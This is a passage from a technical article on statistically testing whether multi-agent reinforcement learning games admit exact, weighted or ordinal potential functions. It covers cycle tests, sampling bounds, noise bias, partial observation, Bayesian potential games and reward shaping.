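| All | 129,654 | 6,483 | 5.08 |
| Neighbouring actions only | 10,584 | 529 | 4.58 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 5,832 | 292 | 4.45 |

The cycles in the smallest set are independent only in the sense that no cycle's sum can be calculated from the others, but their errors are correlated because cycles share payoffs. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when errors are correlated, while the slightly less strict Šidák correction assumes they are independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give an example of correlated returns in which every return in a game is high on snowy days and low on rainy ones.

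Testing fewer cycles lowers the threshold a little but can miss a violation. Suppose two agents have seven actions each. In the widest cycle, both switch between their first and last actions, and its sum is the total of the sums of the 36 cycles between neighbouring actions. If each of those has a true sum of 0.1, the widest has a true sum of 3.6. All 37 estimates have the same standard error, so the violation is easier to detect in the widest cycle.

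Testing the whole table at once avoids choosing among cycles. This approach comes from statistical ranking, where researchers fit ratings to the results of pairwise comparisons. The ratings correspond to the potential, and the cyclic part consists of patterns such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) separates these parts by least squares, as Candogan and colleagues later did for games. Singh and Davidov's *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) turns the size of the cyclic part into a formal test by calculating how large the squared residuals should be if there is no cyclic part and the errors are normal. Their method found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams.

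The tester fits a potential and dummy terms to the game's estimated payoffs by least squares, then multiplies the sum of squared residuals by $K/\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are cycles in the smallest sufficient set. In the four-agent example, the distribution's mean is 5,832, and a 5% test rejects when the statistic exceeds about 6,011.

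This test is good at detecting small violations spread across many payoffs. It has an 80% chance of detecting residuals with a root mean square of only 0.17 of a payoff's standard error, even though no single cycle would stand out. If only one payoff deviates, it must be off by about 21 standard errors to have the same chance of detection, compared with about 17 at most for the corrected test of all the four-cycles.

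Both tests need complete cycles. Singh and Davidov prove that their test has no power when the comparisons form a tree, with only one route between any two items, because ratings then fit perfectly. Similarly, a tester who runs only some combinations of policies can always fit a potential unless those combinations include a cycle in which at least two agents deviate.

### How far off the estimated gap can be

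Suppose every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. A gain is the difference between two payoffs, so each estimated gain is within $2\epsilon$ of the truth. For any candidate potential, replacing the estimates with the true payoffs therefore changes the worst mismatch by at most $2\epsilon$. The same limit applies to the best candidate's worst mismatch, which is the gap:

$$|\hat\alpha - \alpha| \le 2\epsilon.$$

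No smaller limit holds in general. With two agents and two actions each, α is $|S|/4$, and eight errors of size $\epsilon$ can change $S$ by $8\epsilon$ and therefore α by $2\epsilon$.

This is a case of a more general result in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). If payoff errors of at most $\epsilon$ can change some property of a game by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ at any point, they can change the property's maximum and minimum by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ too. For both regret and the mismatch, $\lambda$ is 2. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that an equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the true one.

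To use the bound, the tester needs an $\epsilon$ that holds for every payoff at once. If returns lie in a range of width $c$ and the table has $M$ payoffs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with probability $1-\delta$ when

$$K \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2M/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

This formula assumes the worst variance that the range allows. If the tester knows that no return has a variance above $v$, Bennett's inequality gives

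$$K \ge 2\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\epsilon} + \frac{v}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The game with four agents and seven actions each has 9,604 payoffs. If returns lie between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 10, estimating every payoff to within 0.5 at 95% confidence takes about 257,000 episodes per combination of actions by Hoeffding's formula and 12,000 by Bennett's. These estimates determine α to within 1. Cousins and colleagues also give a version that uses estimated variances, and an algorithm that stops sampling a combination once its payoff estimates are accurate enough.

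That algorithm suits a test for a potential. An alternative from Areyan Viqueira and colleagues saves episodes in a search for equilibria by dropping combinations that are clearly not equilibria, but a potential has to fit the gains at those combinations too.

Tuyls and colleagues estimated a payoff table for a small poker game, with three learned policies per player and returns between −13 and 13. They played 100 games for each combination of policies. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that every payoff estimated this way is within about 4.7 of its true value. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.05 would take 886,000 games per combination.

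Yet 100 games may be enough to reject a potential in that table. The largest four-cycle has cross-effects of −4.00 and 4.28, so its sum is 8.28 in absolute value and the estimated α is at least 2.07. If the difference between the players' returns had a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the sum would be 1.6, and 8.28 would be about five standard errors from zero. The guarantee is much more conservative than a test of one cycle because it covers every payoff and every distribution of returns within the range.

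*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives another example of a loose bound. In a small auction with 20 samples per combination, Bennett's inequality gave an $\epsilon$ of 5.63, but the equilibrium computed from the estimates had a true regret of only 0.01.

### Why noise lowers potentialness

The harmonic part of an estimated game is the true harmonic part plus the harmonic part of the errors. In a true potential game only the errors contribute, so the estimated score falls below 1. When each of $n$ agents has $m$ actions and the errors are independent,

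$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat X_H \rVert^2 = \lVert X_H \rVert^2 + \frac{m\,d\,\sigma^2}{K},$$

where $d$ is the size of the smallest sufficient set of cycles. The errors also add $m(m^n-1)\sigma^2/K$ to the squared size of the potential part, but this doesn't make up for the harmonic part they create.

The table gives typical scores for a true potential game with two agents and ten actions each. The potential's 100 values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

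| Standard error of each payoff | Typical estimated potentialness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| Very large | 0.53 |

The last value is the typical score of a game with random payoffs. Bias shrinks slowly because halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. If each return has a standard deviation of 1, reaching a typical score of 0.99 takes about 4,400 episodes per combination.

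More comparisons also allow more cycles. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) find that the results of tournaments between competitors with random traits become more cyclic as more pairs compete, and less cyclic when a competitor's performances against different rivals are more strongly correlated.

The tester can remove most of the bias. Singh and Davidov show that the average squared residual tends to the true cyclic part plus $\sigma^2/K$, and they estimate $\sigma^2$ from repeated comparisons of the same pair. In a game, the tester can estimate it from repeated episodes of the same combination, whether or not a potential exists. The tester then subtracts $md\hat\sigma^2/K$ from the squared harmonic norm and treats a negative result as zero. The correction for the potential part works the same way.

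Simulation can show how far noise alone would lower the score. The tester fits a potential game to the estimates, then repeatedly adds random errors about as large as the noise in the estimates and records each score. The repetition adds little computing time. Bichler and colleagues note that the matrices that are slow to compute depend only on the numbers of agents and actions, so the tester can reuse them for every simulated game. For four agents with seven actions each, computing the matrices took two to three minutes, and computing each score after that was very fast.

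Noise also biases the estimated gap, but upwards. In a true potential game, the gap α is zero and the estimate can't be negative, so any error is an overestimate. With two agents, two actions each and a standard error of 0.5 on the cycle sum, the estimate averages about 0.1. Resampling the episodes, a common way to find a confidence interval, doesn't fix this, because almost every resampled table has a positive gap. The interval therefore excludes zero even when a potential exists.

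### Showing that the gap is small

No amount of noisy data can show that α is exactly zero, because a game with a tiny positive α would produce almost the same data. Failing to reject the hypothesis that a potential exists is also poor evidence that one does. Suppose a game between two agents with two actions each has an estimated cycle sum of 0.3, and $\sigma$ is 10. The standard error is 0.5 after 3,200 episodes per combination and 5 after only 32. An ordinary test doesn't reject a potential in either case. But at 95% confidence, α is below 0.28 with 3,200 episodes and only below 2.1 with 32, which doesn't rule out the gap of matching pennies.

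The test for concave potentials in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) limits false rejections but not false acceptances.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the null hypothesis that the gap is at least some tolerance $\tau$ and checking whether the data reject it.

1. Choose $\tau$ before seeing the data, for example as the largest regret that the application can tolerate.
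2. Find an $\epsilon$ that holds for all payoffs at once with probability $1-\delta$.
3. Compute $\hat\alpha$ from the estimated table.
4. Conclude that α is below $\tau$ if $\hat\alpha + 2\epsilon < \tau$, and above it if $\hat\alpha - 2\epsilon > \tau$. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The chance of a wrong conclusion is at most $\delta$. If $\hat\alpha - 2\epsilon$ is above zero, the data also rule out an exact potential, even when $\alpha$ is small enough to be acceptable. A tester who runs more episodes after an inconclusive result has to divide $\delta$ among the rounds, as Areyan Viqueria and colleagues do in their algorithm, because repeated checking otherwise raises the chance of an error.

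*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) tests whether pairwise comparisons are consistent with a ranking, meaning that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The test assumes that at least one group of three items violates this rule, and rejects that assumption only if every group gives clear evidence of following it. Toyoda proves that the false-positive rate doesn't grow with the number of groups, so the test needs no correction for multiple testing.

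The same reasoning applies to a game. The tester can fit a candidate potential to half the episodes and use the other half to test whether the mismatch on each deviation is below $\tau$. If the tester concludes that $\alpha$ is below $\tau$ only when every test succeeds at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion is at most 5%, however many deviations there are. Requiring every test to succeed also makes an inconclusive result more likely. In the game with four agents and seven actions each, all 28,812 deviations have to pass, so the tolerance $\tau$ must be several standard errors wide even if the potential fits perfectly.

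Data can support an ordinal potential more directly, because the ordinal test uses only the signs of gains. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) calculates how many episodes are enough to get every payoff comparison right with probability $1-\delta$, provided that the compared payoffs differ by at least $\Delta$. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the game with four agents needs about 10,300 episodes per combination at 95% confidence. The result doesn't apply if an agent is exactly indifferent between two actions, because sampling can't distinguish a tie from a very small gain.

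### Common random numbers

A tester can often reduce noise by using the same random conditions, such as the weather or the cards dealt, for every combination of policies. If a condition adds the same amount to an agent's return whatever the agents do, it cancels out of that agent's cross-effect. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 100 and such conditions account for 90. The remaining variance is 10, so the earlier example needs 320 episodes per combination instead of 3,200.

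Cousins and colleagues use this design and count the number of random conditions separately from the number of simulations. This matters when conditions are expensive to collect. In an auction, for example, learning how much bidders value the item may require market research, but each set of values can then be used to simulate every combination of bids.

Reusing a random seed doesn't guarantee that the conditions match. If one policy takes an extra turn that makes the simulator draw an extra random number, every later draw may apply to a different event. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence of numbers reduces this problem. The tester should also calculate the cycle sum separately for each set of conditions and take the standard error from the spread of those sums, because the formula $8\sigma^2/K$ leaves out the correlation between returns that share conditions.

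A tester who can't control the conditions may be able to adjust for them afterwards. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* describes a simulated supply chain in which each run took seven hours of processor time and customer demand varied widely. Researchers estimated how payoffs depended on demand and corrected for runs with unusually high or low demand. This cut the number of runs they needed by up to half.

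### Truncated episodes

A discounted return is an infinite sum, but a simulation has to stop. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as *Gradient play in stochastic games* assumes, stopping after $T$ steps leaves out at most

$$b = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $b$ is 37 after 100 steps, 0.66 after 500 and 0.004 after 1,000. The omission lowers every payoff by between 0 and $b$, so each gain, and therefore α, is off by at most $b$. Running more episodes doesn't reduce this error.

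Truncating episodes can make a game appear to have a potential when it has none. In the prisoner's dilemma with a memory, the cycle that sums to 27 when $\gamma = 0.9$ sums to 16.5 if episodes stop after ten steps, and to zero if they stop after one, because the conflict in that game comes entirely from later steps.

Stopping at random removes the bias. If an episode continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, the undiscounted sum of its rewards equals the discounted return on average. Random stopping also adds noise. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted return of exactly 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, but with random stopping its total has a standard deviation of about 99.5. Using the same stopping times for every combination cancels much of that noise.

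### Heavy tails

Rare, extreme returns can make the estimated standard error far too small. Suppose a self-driving car's return is constant except when it crashes, which lowers the return by 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 episodes. The standard deviation is 10, as in the earlier examples. But a sample of 3,200 episodes has a 73% chance of containing no crash, which would make the estimated standard deviation zero. If one policy makes crashes more likely, the tester could miss the difference and be certain that there is none.

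Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that resampling methods can be too optimistic when returns are skewed or contain outliers, because these methods can only reuse values already in the sample. Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities remain valid if the stated range includes the crash, but with such a wide range the tester needs many more episodes. If returns have no known limits, the tester must instead assume something about how quickly extreme values become rare.

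The median of means is a more robust estimate of the average. The tester divides the episodes into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. This gives reliable error limits whenever the variance is finite, but the tester still needs a limit on the variance from another source, because 3,200 crash-free episodes can't supply one. The median of the individual returns is not a substitute, because it estimates a different quantity, and a table of median returns may have no potential even when the expected returns have one.

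## Partial observation

Partial observation causes two problems. The agents may see only part of the state, as in the simulated chase where only the leader can always see its targets. This limits the policies they can use and so changes the game. The evaluator may also see only part of the state, and may then test a different game from the one the agents are playing.

### A potential depends on the allowed policies

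A potential is defined for a game and a particular set of policies for each agent. If some policies are removed, every remaining unilateral deviation was also possible in the larger game, so the old potential still matches its gain. Losing a sensor therefore preserves an exact potential if its only effect is to remove policies from each agent's set. The policies have to be removed from each agent's set separately, because a joint restriction, such as a rule that two robots may not both take the charger, would remove some of the cycles that the four-cycle test needs.

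A game that passes the test on the smaller set of policies may still fail it on the larger set. Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state never changes. A policy that depends only on the current state then defects with the same probability at every step. Over such policies, the game has an exact potential, which is the discounted sum of the one-round potential.

If each agent can remember the previous round, it can use the conditional policy, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. This policy brings back the cycle that sums to 27 when $\gamma = 0.9$, although the last round is now recorded in the agents' memories instead of the state. Observation histories that contain information about what another agent did can therefore prevent a potential from existing, just as a changing state can.

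Such traces can be easy to overlook. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's four possible payoffs are all different, so it can infer the other agent's last action from its own last reward. A network with memory that takes its last reward as an input can therefore learn the conditional policy without observing the other agent.

The set of policies also matters when interpreting published scores. Bichler and colleagues found that potentialness rises with bidders' uncertainty about one another, but they allowed only strategies in which bids never fall as the bidder's value rises. With four possible values and four possible bids, only 35 of 256 strategies meet this condition, and the pattern might not hold for the full set.

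### A hidden state that the evaluator averages out

Suppose two agents play matching pennies. Half the time agent 1 wins if the coins match, and the other half agent 1 wins if they differ. An evaluator who can't see which version is in play assigns each pair of actions many times and averages the payoffs. Every average is zero, so the table of averages passes the exact test with a constant potential.

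If agent 1 can see the version, it can show heads in the normal one and tails in the reversed one. It then wins every time if agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 2 can switch to always showing tails and win every time, agent 1 can respond by reversing its rule, and so on. Each of the four moves in this cycle raises the payoff of the agent making it by 2, as in ordinary matching pennies.

| What the agents see | Largest four-cycle sum | Exact potential? |
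|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the version | 0 | yes |
| Only agent 1 sees it | 8 | no |
| Both see it | 8 | no |
| Each sees one of two coins that together determine it | 8 | no |

In the last row, the version is normal if two tossed coins agree and reversed if they differ. Each agent sees one coin, so neither can tell which version it is in. But if each agent shows the same side as its coin, agent 1 always wins. If agent 2 switches to showing the opposite side while agent 1 keeps matching its coin, agent 2 always wins. Checking that no single agent knows the hidden state is therefore not enough to justify averaging over it.

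Building an empirical game from policies that run on the inputs the agents receive lets the evaluator avoid the error without seeing the state. Averaging over states is then correct, because that average is the policy's expected return. The table still has to include policies that use the hidden information, since a table with only "always heads" and "always tails" would again contain only zeros.

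For agents that know nothing about the state, averaging over it gives the right table. If state $s$ has probability $p(s)$ and a four-cycle sums to $S(s)$ in that state, the sum in the averaged game is

$$\bar S = \sum_s p(s)\,S(s).$$

In the example this is $\frac12 \times 8 + \frac12 \times (-8) = 0$. Averaging can hide a failure because terms of opposite sign cancel, but it can't create one, since the average is zero whenever every $S(s)$ is zero.

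This argument doesn't cover ordinal potentials. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, but each gets an extra 3 for showing heads in one state and loses 3 for showing heads in the other. Switching sides changes an agent's matching-pennies payoff by only 2, so both agents always prefer heads in the first state and tails in the second, and the game in each state has an ordinal potential. But if the states are equally likely and the agents can't see which one they are in, the bonus and penalty cancel on average. The agents are then playing ordinary matching pennies, which has no ordinal potential.

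The argument also requires the state probabilities $p(s)$ to be the same for every combination of actions. This condition fails in logs of agents who act on information about the state. Suppose agent 1 receives 1 in state A and 0 in state B regardless of the actions, and agent 2 always receives 0. The states are equally likely, and each agent independently picks heads 50% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. Agent 1's average recorded payoff is then 0.24 when both pick heads, 0.74 when one does and 0.96 when neither does. Its apparent cross-effect is −0.27 and agent 2's is 0, so the logged table fails the test even though neither agent can affect any payoff. Assigning the actions independently of the state removes this error.

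### Bayesian potential games

Economists model private information with Bayesian games. Chance draws a state $\omega$, each agent receives a private signal, often called its type, and a strategy assigns an action to every signal. The idea of a Bayesian potential game comes from van Heumen, Peleg and colleagues, in *Axiomatic characterizations of solutions for Bayesian games*, published in 1996. It requires a potential in every state:

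$$u_i(a,\omega) = v(a,\omega) + d_i(a_{-i},\omega).$$

As *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) makes explicit, the dummy term may depend on the hidden state as well as on the other agents' actions.

*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) explains why this condition works whatever the agents observe. When one agent changes its strategy, its payoff and $v$ change by the same amount in each state, so their averages do too. This makes the expected value of $v$ an exact potential over strategies. So averaging can't create a failure for informed agents either, as long as no agent's actions affect what the others observe. The prisoner's dilemma with memory doesn't meet that last requirement.

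The condition covers some familiar games. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* extends Rosenthal's traffic model to drivers with incomplete information and shows that the resulting games have potentials. Einy and Haimanko (2022) prove in *Pure-strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Potential Games with Absolutely Continuous Information* that a Bayesian potential game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, even if there are infinitely many possible signals. They assume that the signals are not too tightly linked, which rules out two agents reading the same continuous measurement.

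As in ordinary potential games, the equilibria are those of a team whose members all receive $v$. But Ui points out that more information can make the original agents worse off if their goals differ, while it can't lower the best result the team can achieve.

Suppose, for example, that each agent in a prisoner's dilemma has two buttons, and chance decides which button means cooperate and which means defect, with the same assignment for both agents. If neither agent knows the assignment, each receives −1.5 on average whichever buttons they press, and the potential averages 1. If both know it, both defect, which raises the potential to 2 but lowers each agent's payoff to −2.

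A planner would also need to know the assignment to have both agents cooperate at a total cost of 2, because without that information every choice costs 3. The ratio of these costs is 1.5, and *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (2015) calls this kind of ratio the information gap.

### A potential equation for groups

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-group Bayesian Games*, give a test for agents who share information within groups but not between them. The method treats each possible type of each group as a separate player, whose payoff is the group's average payoff weighted by the probabilities of the types involved. This turns the Bayesian game into an ordinary payoff table. The converted game has a potential $F$ if and only if the linear equations

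$$C_{\ell,T}(a) = F(a) + d_{\ell,T}(a_{-(\ell,T)})$$

have a solution, where $C_{\ell,T}$ is the payoff of group $\ell$ with type $T$, and the dummy term $d_{\ell,T}$ does not depend on that player's own action. This is Cheng's potential equation with types included.

If the original game has a potential for every combination of types, the converted game has one too. Yuan and colleagues note that the converted game can have a potential even when the original lacks one for some combination of types. With two groups, this can happen only if the failure involves types that never occur together. Each group can change its action for one type and keep the rest of its strategy fixed, so a four-cycle can isolate any pair of types. With three groups, each such cycle averages over the third group's types, so failures of opposite sign can cancel.

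The converted table grows quickly. Two groups with ten types and ten actions each become 20 players with $10^{20}$ combinations of actions. Because a four-cycle can isolate a pair of types, the evaluator can instead check 100 tables of 100 combinations each.

Yuan and colleagues demonstrate the method on an auction with three bidders in two groups and find a potential. The example is an easy test. The first bidder forms one group and bids 57 or 68, but the second bidder always bids at least 70, so neither group can affect the other's payoff.

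The basic test covers only deviations by a whole group, judged by the group's average payoff, so one member might still gain by deviating alone. A stricter version requires every member's gain to equal the change in the potential. This version also covers deviations by single members, but it can hold only if members of a group never disagree about what the group should do.

### Partially observable Markov potential games

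In a game with many steps, an agent that sees only part of the state may need its whole history to choose well. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) handles this case under three main assumptions.

1. The agents have decoupled dynamics. Each has a local state that only its own actions affect, it receives noisy observations of that state alone, and the starting states are independent.
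2. At every step, each agent's reward is a common function plus a term that depends only on the other agents' local states and actions.
3. Old information fades. If two histories lead to different beliefs about the hidden state, the same new action and observation shrink the distance between those beliefs by a factor of at least $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is positive.

The first two assumptions are enough for an exact potential, even when policies can use an agent's full history of its own observations and actions. The reason is the same as in the earlier wireless example, and the result extends that example to devices that can't read their batteries accurately.

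The histories in this result do not include rewards. Agents use rewards to update their policies between episodes but don't react to them within an episode. If they did, the result could fail. For example, a ten-step prisoner's dilemma without discounting satisfies the first two assumptions, but agents who react to their last reward can follow the conditional policy, and the cycle again sums to 27.

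The third assumption makes learning practical. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Jordan and Kamgarpour replace the game with an approximation in which each agent's state is its last $m$ observations and the actions between them. This approximate game generally has only a near-potential. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, its gap satisfies

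$$\alpha \le 2\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

The mismatch comes entirely from cutting off the histories, and it disappears when $m = H$. An exact equilibrium of the approximate game is also a $2\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original, even against agents that use their full histories.

With 100 steps, no agent can gain more than 100, so even a constant function achieves a gap of 100. The table shows how much memory it takes to bring the bound below 100.

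| $\rho$ | Memory for a bound below 100 | Memory for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 observations | 18 observations |
| 0.1 | 65 observations | 109 observations, more than the whole episode |

The bound is therefore useful when old information fades quickly, which requires states that change unpredictably and observations that are fairly noisy. A hidden feature that never changes, such as a faulty motor, can violate the third assumption because an early clue about it stays relevant.

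Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that agents training separately, without communicating, reach an approximate equilibrium under added conditions on how often training visits each stretch of history. The amount of data needed grows steeply with memory length, though not exponentially with the number of agents. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that remembers 18 observations has about 34 billion possible recent histories. In simulations of a shared transmission channel and a cooperative grid world, the algorithm converged, and longer memories gave better approximations.

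### When agents lose shared information

Agents often train with information they won't have once deployed. If only the value estimates that guide training use that information, and the policies use only local observations, the set of policies is the same in training and deployment. A test for a potential function then applies to both.

If the agents' policies relied on shared observations, they may no longer be an equilibrium once those observations are removed, even if the game still has a potential. Suppose only agent 1 can see the flip of a fair coin. Both agents receive 1 if they both pick the side it shows, 0 if they both pick the other side, and −10 if they pick different sides. With shared observations, both follow the coin and always receive 1. If agent 2 can't see the flip and always picks heads while agent 1 still follows the coin, they average −4.5. Agent 1 could gain 5 by always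 picking heads too, so its regret has risen from 0 to 5, although the agents' identical reward is an exact potential in both cases.

Learning without shared information is difficult even when agents have a common reward. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that agents with different local observations may form inconsistent beliefs about the state. Earlier guarantees for cooperative agents relied on information sharing to avoid this problem, but the required computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

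If agents share observations during the test but not in use, a failed test doesn't show that they will lack a potential function in use. Ending the sharing may remove exactly the policies that let them react to one another, as it would in the prisoner's dilemma with memory. A pass carries over only if every policy available in use was also available during the test. Agents tested without memory but with a full view of the state may later have memory and only a local view. Neither set of policies then contains the other, so neither result carries over.

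## Approximate and altered rewards

The reward that trains the agents may differ from the reward in the test, so a tester can measure every payoff correctly and still test the wrong game. The training reward may come from a learned model, or developers may add bonuses to it, rescale it or cut off its extremes. Running more episodes reduces the random error in sampled returns but not these differences. Some of them don't affect whether a potential exists, while others can give teammates opposing incentives.

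### Which errors a potential absorbs

Suppose a one-shot game has an exact potential $\phi$, but agent $i$ trains on

$$\hat u_i(a) = u_i(a) + e(a) + d_i(a_{-i}) + \xi_i(a).$$

The error $e$ is common to all agents, $d_i$ is a dummy term, and $\xi_i$ is specific to agent $i$. If every $\xi_i$ is zero, each payoff is a common function plus a dummy term, so $\phi + e$ is an exact potential for the training game. The game still has an exact potential if each non-zero $\xi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own action, since its cross-effect is then zero. Otherwise, it usually has none.

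An error shared by all the agents' rewards can still change what they learn. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards instead of its own. The game has an exact potential before and after this change, but the only equilibrium moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Similarly, a test for a potential can't detect that every agent has the same wrong objective.

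Adding the same error to every agent's reward is also only guaranteed to preserve a potential if the original potential is exact. In the coordination game where matching gives the first agent 1 and the second agent 2, subtracting 1.5 from both agents' rewards for matching leaves −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first agent now wants to differ and the second wants to match, so the common subtraction has turned a weighted potential game into a form of matching pennies.

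In a game with changing states, an error common to every agent's reward has the same discounted sum for each agent, so adding that sum to an exact potential gives an exact potential for the altered game. Adding a term that depends on the state and the agent's own action can leave the game without a potential, although Garrido-Merchán states that a shared reward plus such a term is enough for a Markov potential game. In the earlier example of agents who prefer opposite states, the rewards have this form, with a shared part of zero, but the game has no potential.

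### A team whose rewards almost agree

Suppose each agent's reward is $r_i = r + \xi_i$, where $r$ is common and $|\xi_i| \le \kappa$ everywhere. Take the long-run value of the common reward as the candidate potential:

$$\Phi(s,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The difference $V_i - \Phi$ is the discounted sum of $\xi_i$, so it lies between $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ and $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. When agent $i$ deviates, the mismatch between its gain and the change in $\Phi$ is the change in $V_i - \Phi$. Therefore

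$$\alpha \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

Guo and colleagues publish a looser bound, $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their proof contains the same limit on $V_i - \Phi$, but they apply it only to the steps after the first and then let the mismatch build up again over time. The table compares the bounds for $\kappa = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ | $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Largest possible return |
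|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

A constant function achieves a gap no larger than the value in the last column. The tighter bound improves on that value whenever κ is below 0.5, but the published bound improves on it only when κ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

No smaller bound in terms of κ and γ holds for every game. If two agents play matching pennies at every step, with a common reward of zero, κ is 1 and a single four-cycle shows that α is at least $2/(1-\gamma)$.

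Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates stayed well below their formula in a three-agent voting game with a parameter κ of 0.1. Some private preferences in that game are worth up to 10 times this parameter, as much as the whole common reward, so the correct κ to use in either formula is about 1.

A tester who doesn't know the intended common reward can set $r$, for each state and combination of actions, to the midpoint between the agents' highest and lowest rewards. Then κ is half the largest difference between two agents' rewards for the same state and actions, and α is at most the full difference divided by $1-\gamma$.

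### Changes made during training

A tester should use the reward that drives the updates when predicting how learning will behave, and the reward that applies in use when judging whether agents would gain by deviating afterwards. The two can differ by design. For example, Lakheshar and Rezagholi suggest training on their altered rewards for a burn-in phase and then restoring the originals. A pass on the altered rewards then applies only to the burn-in phase.

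The table shows which properties survive some common changes in every game that has them.

| Change | Exact potential | Weighted potential | Ordinal potential | Same equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bonus for every agent | yes | not always | not always | not always |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive scale factor per agent | becomes weighted | yes | yes | yes |
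| Clipping | not always | not always | not always | not always |
| Entropy bonus for own policy | if actions don't affect the state | if actions don't affect the state | not always | not always |
| Different discount factors | not always | not always | not always | not always |

### Potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, "potential" also has a different meaning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give an agent hints without changing its best policy. The designer chooses a function $\Psi$ of the state, such as minus the distance to a goal, and adds $\gamma\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Unlike the potential of a game, which assigns a value to each combination of actions or policies, $\Psi$ assigns a value to each state.

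Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)\right] = -\Psi(s_0).$$

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this identity to prove that shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. The identity also implies the stronger result that shaping leaves the gain from every deviation unchanged, because it shifts each agent's return by an amount that depends only on the starting state. Any potential function for the original game is therefore also one for the shaped game, and α stays the same.

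Each agent can have its own $\Psi$ without changing the game's equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves this, and also proves that any other bonus based only on the old and new states can change the equilibria of some game. The paper requires $\Psi$ to be zero wherever an episode ends, since otherwise the last term doesn't cancel and the agents can influence it. The bonus must also use the agent's own discount factor. If a designer uses 1 instead of 0.99 and $\Psi$ ranges from 0 to 10, the leftover terms can add as much as 10 to a return.

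Shaping can still determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, the first agent could take a safe reward of 9 or move to a state where the agents received 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on 10 in 72% of runs. With a helpful $\Psi$ they did so in every run, and with a misleading one they always chose the safe 9. A misleading bonus that was not of the shaping form taught them to mismatch, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

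The function $\Psi$ can also change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this still preserves the equilibria, though algorithms that reuse stored experience need care. Recalculating both terms of a stored bonus with the current $\Psi$ keeps the form that makes them cancel. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses dynamic shaping to reward cooperating robots for their estimated contributions, because those estimates change as the robots learn.

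A bonus that cancels out of the return can still dominate training updates if the algorithm rescales rewards before adding them up. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies single language-model agents trained with GRPO, a method that standardises rewards within a group of samples. The groups contained up to 200 steps, so the algorithm divided by the spread of the per-step bonuses rather than the spread of their sums over a run. This scaled even a tiny bonus up to full size, and some steps received standardised scores of 5 to 9 in absolute value.

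### Scaling, normalisation and clipping

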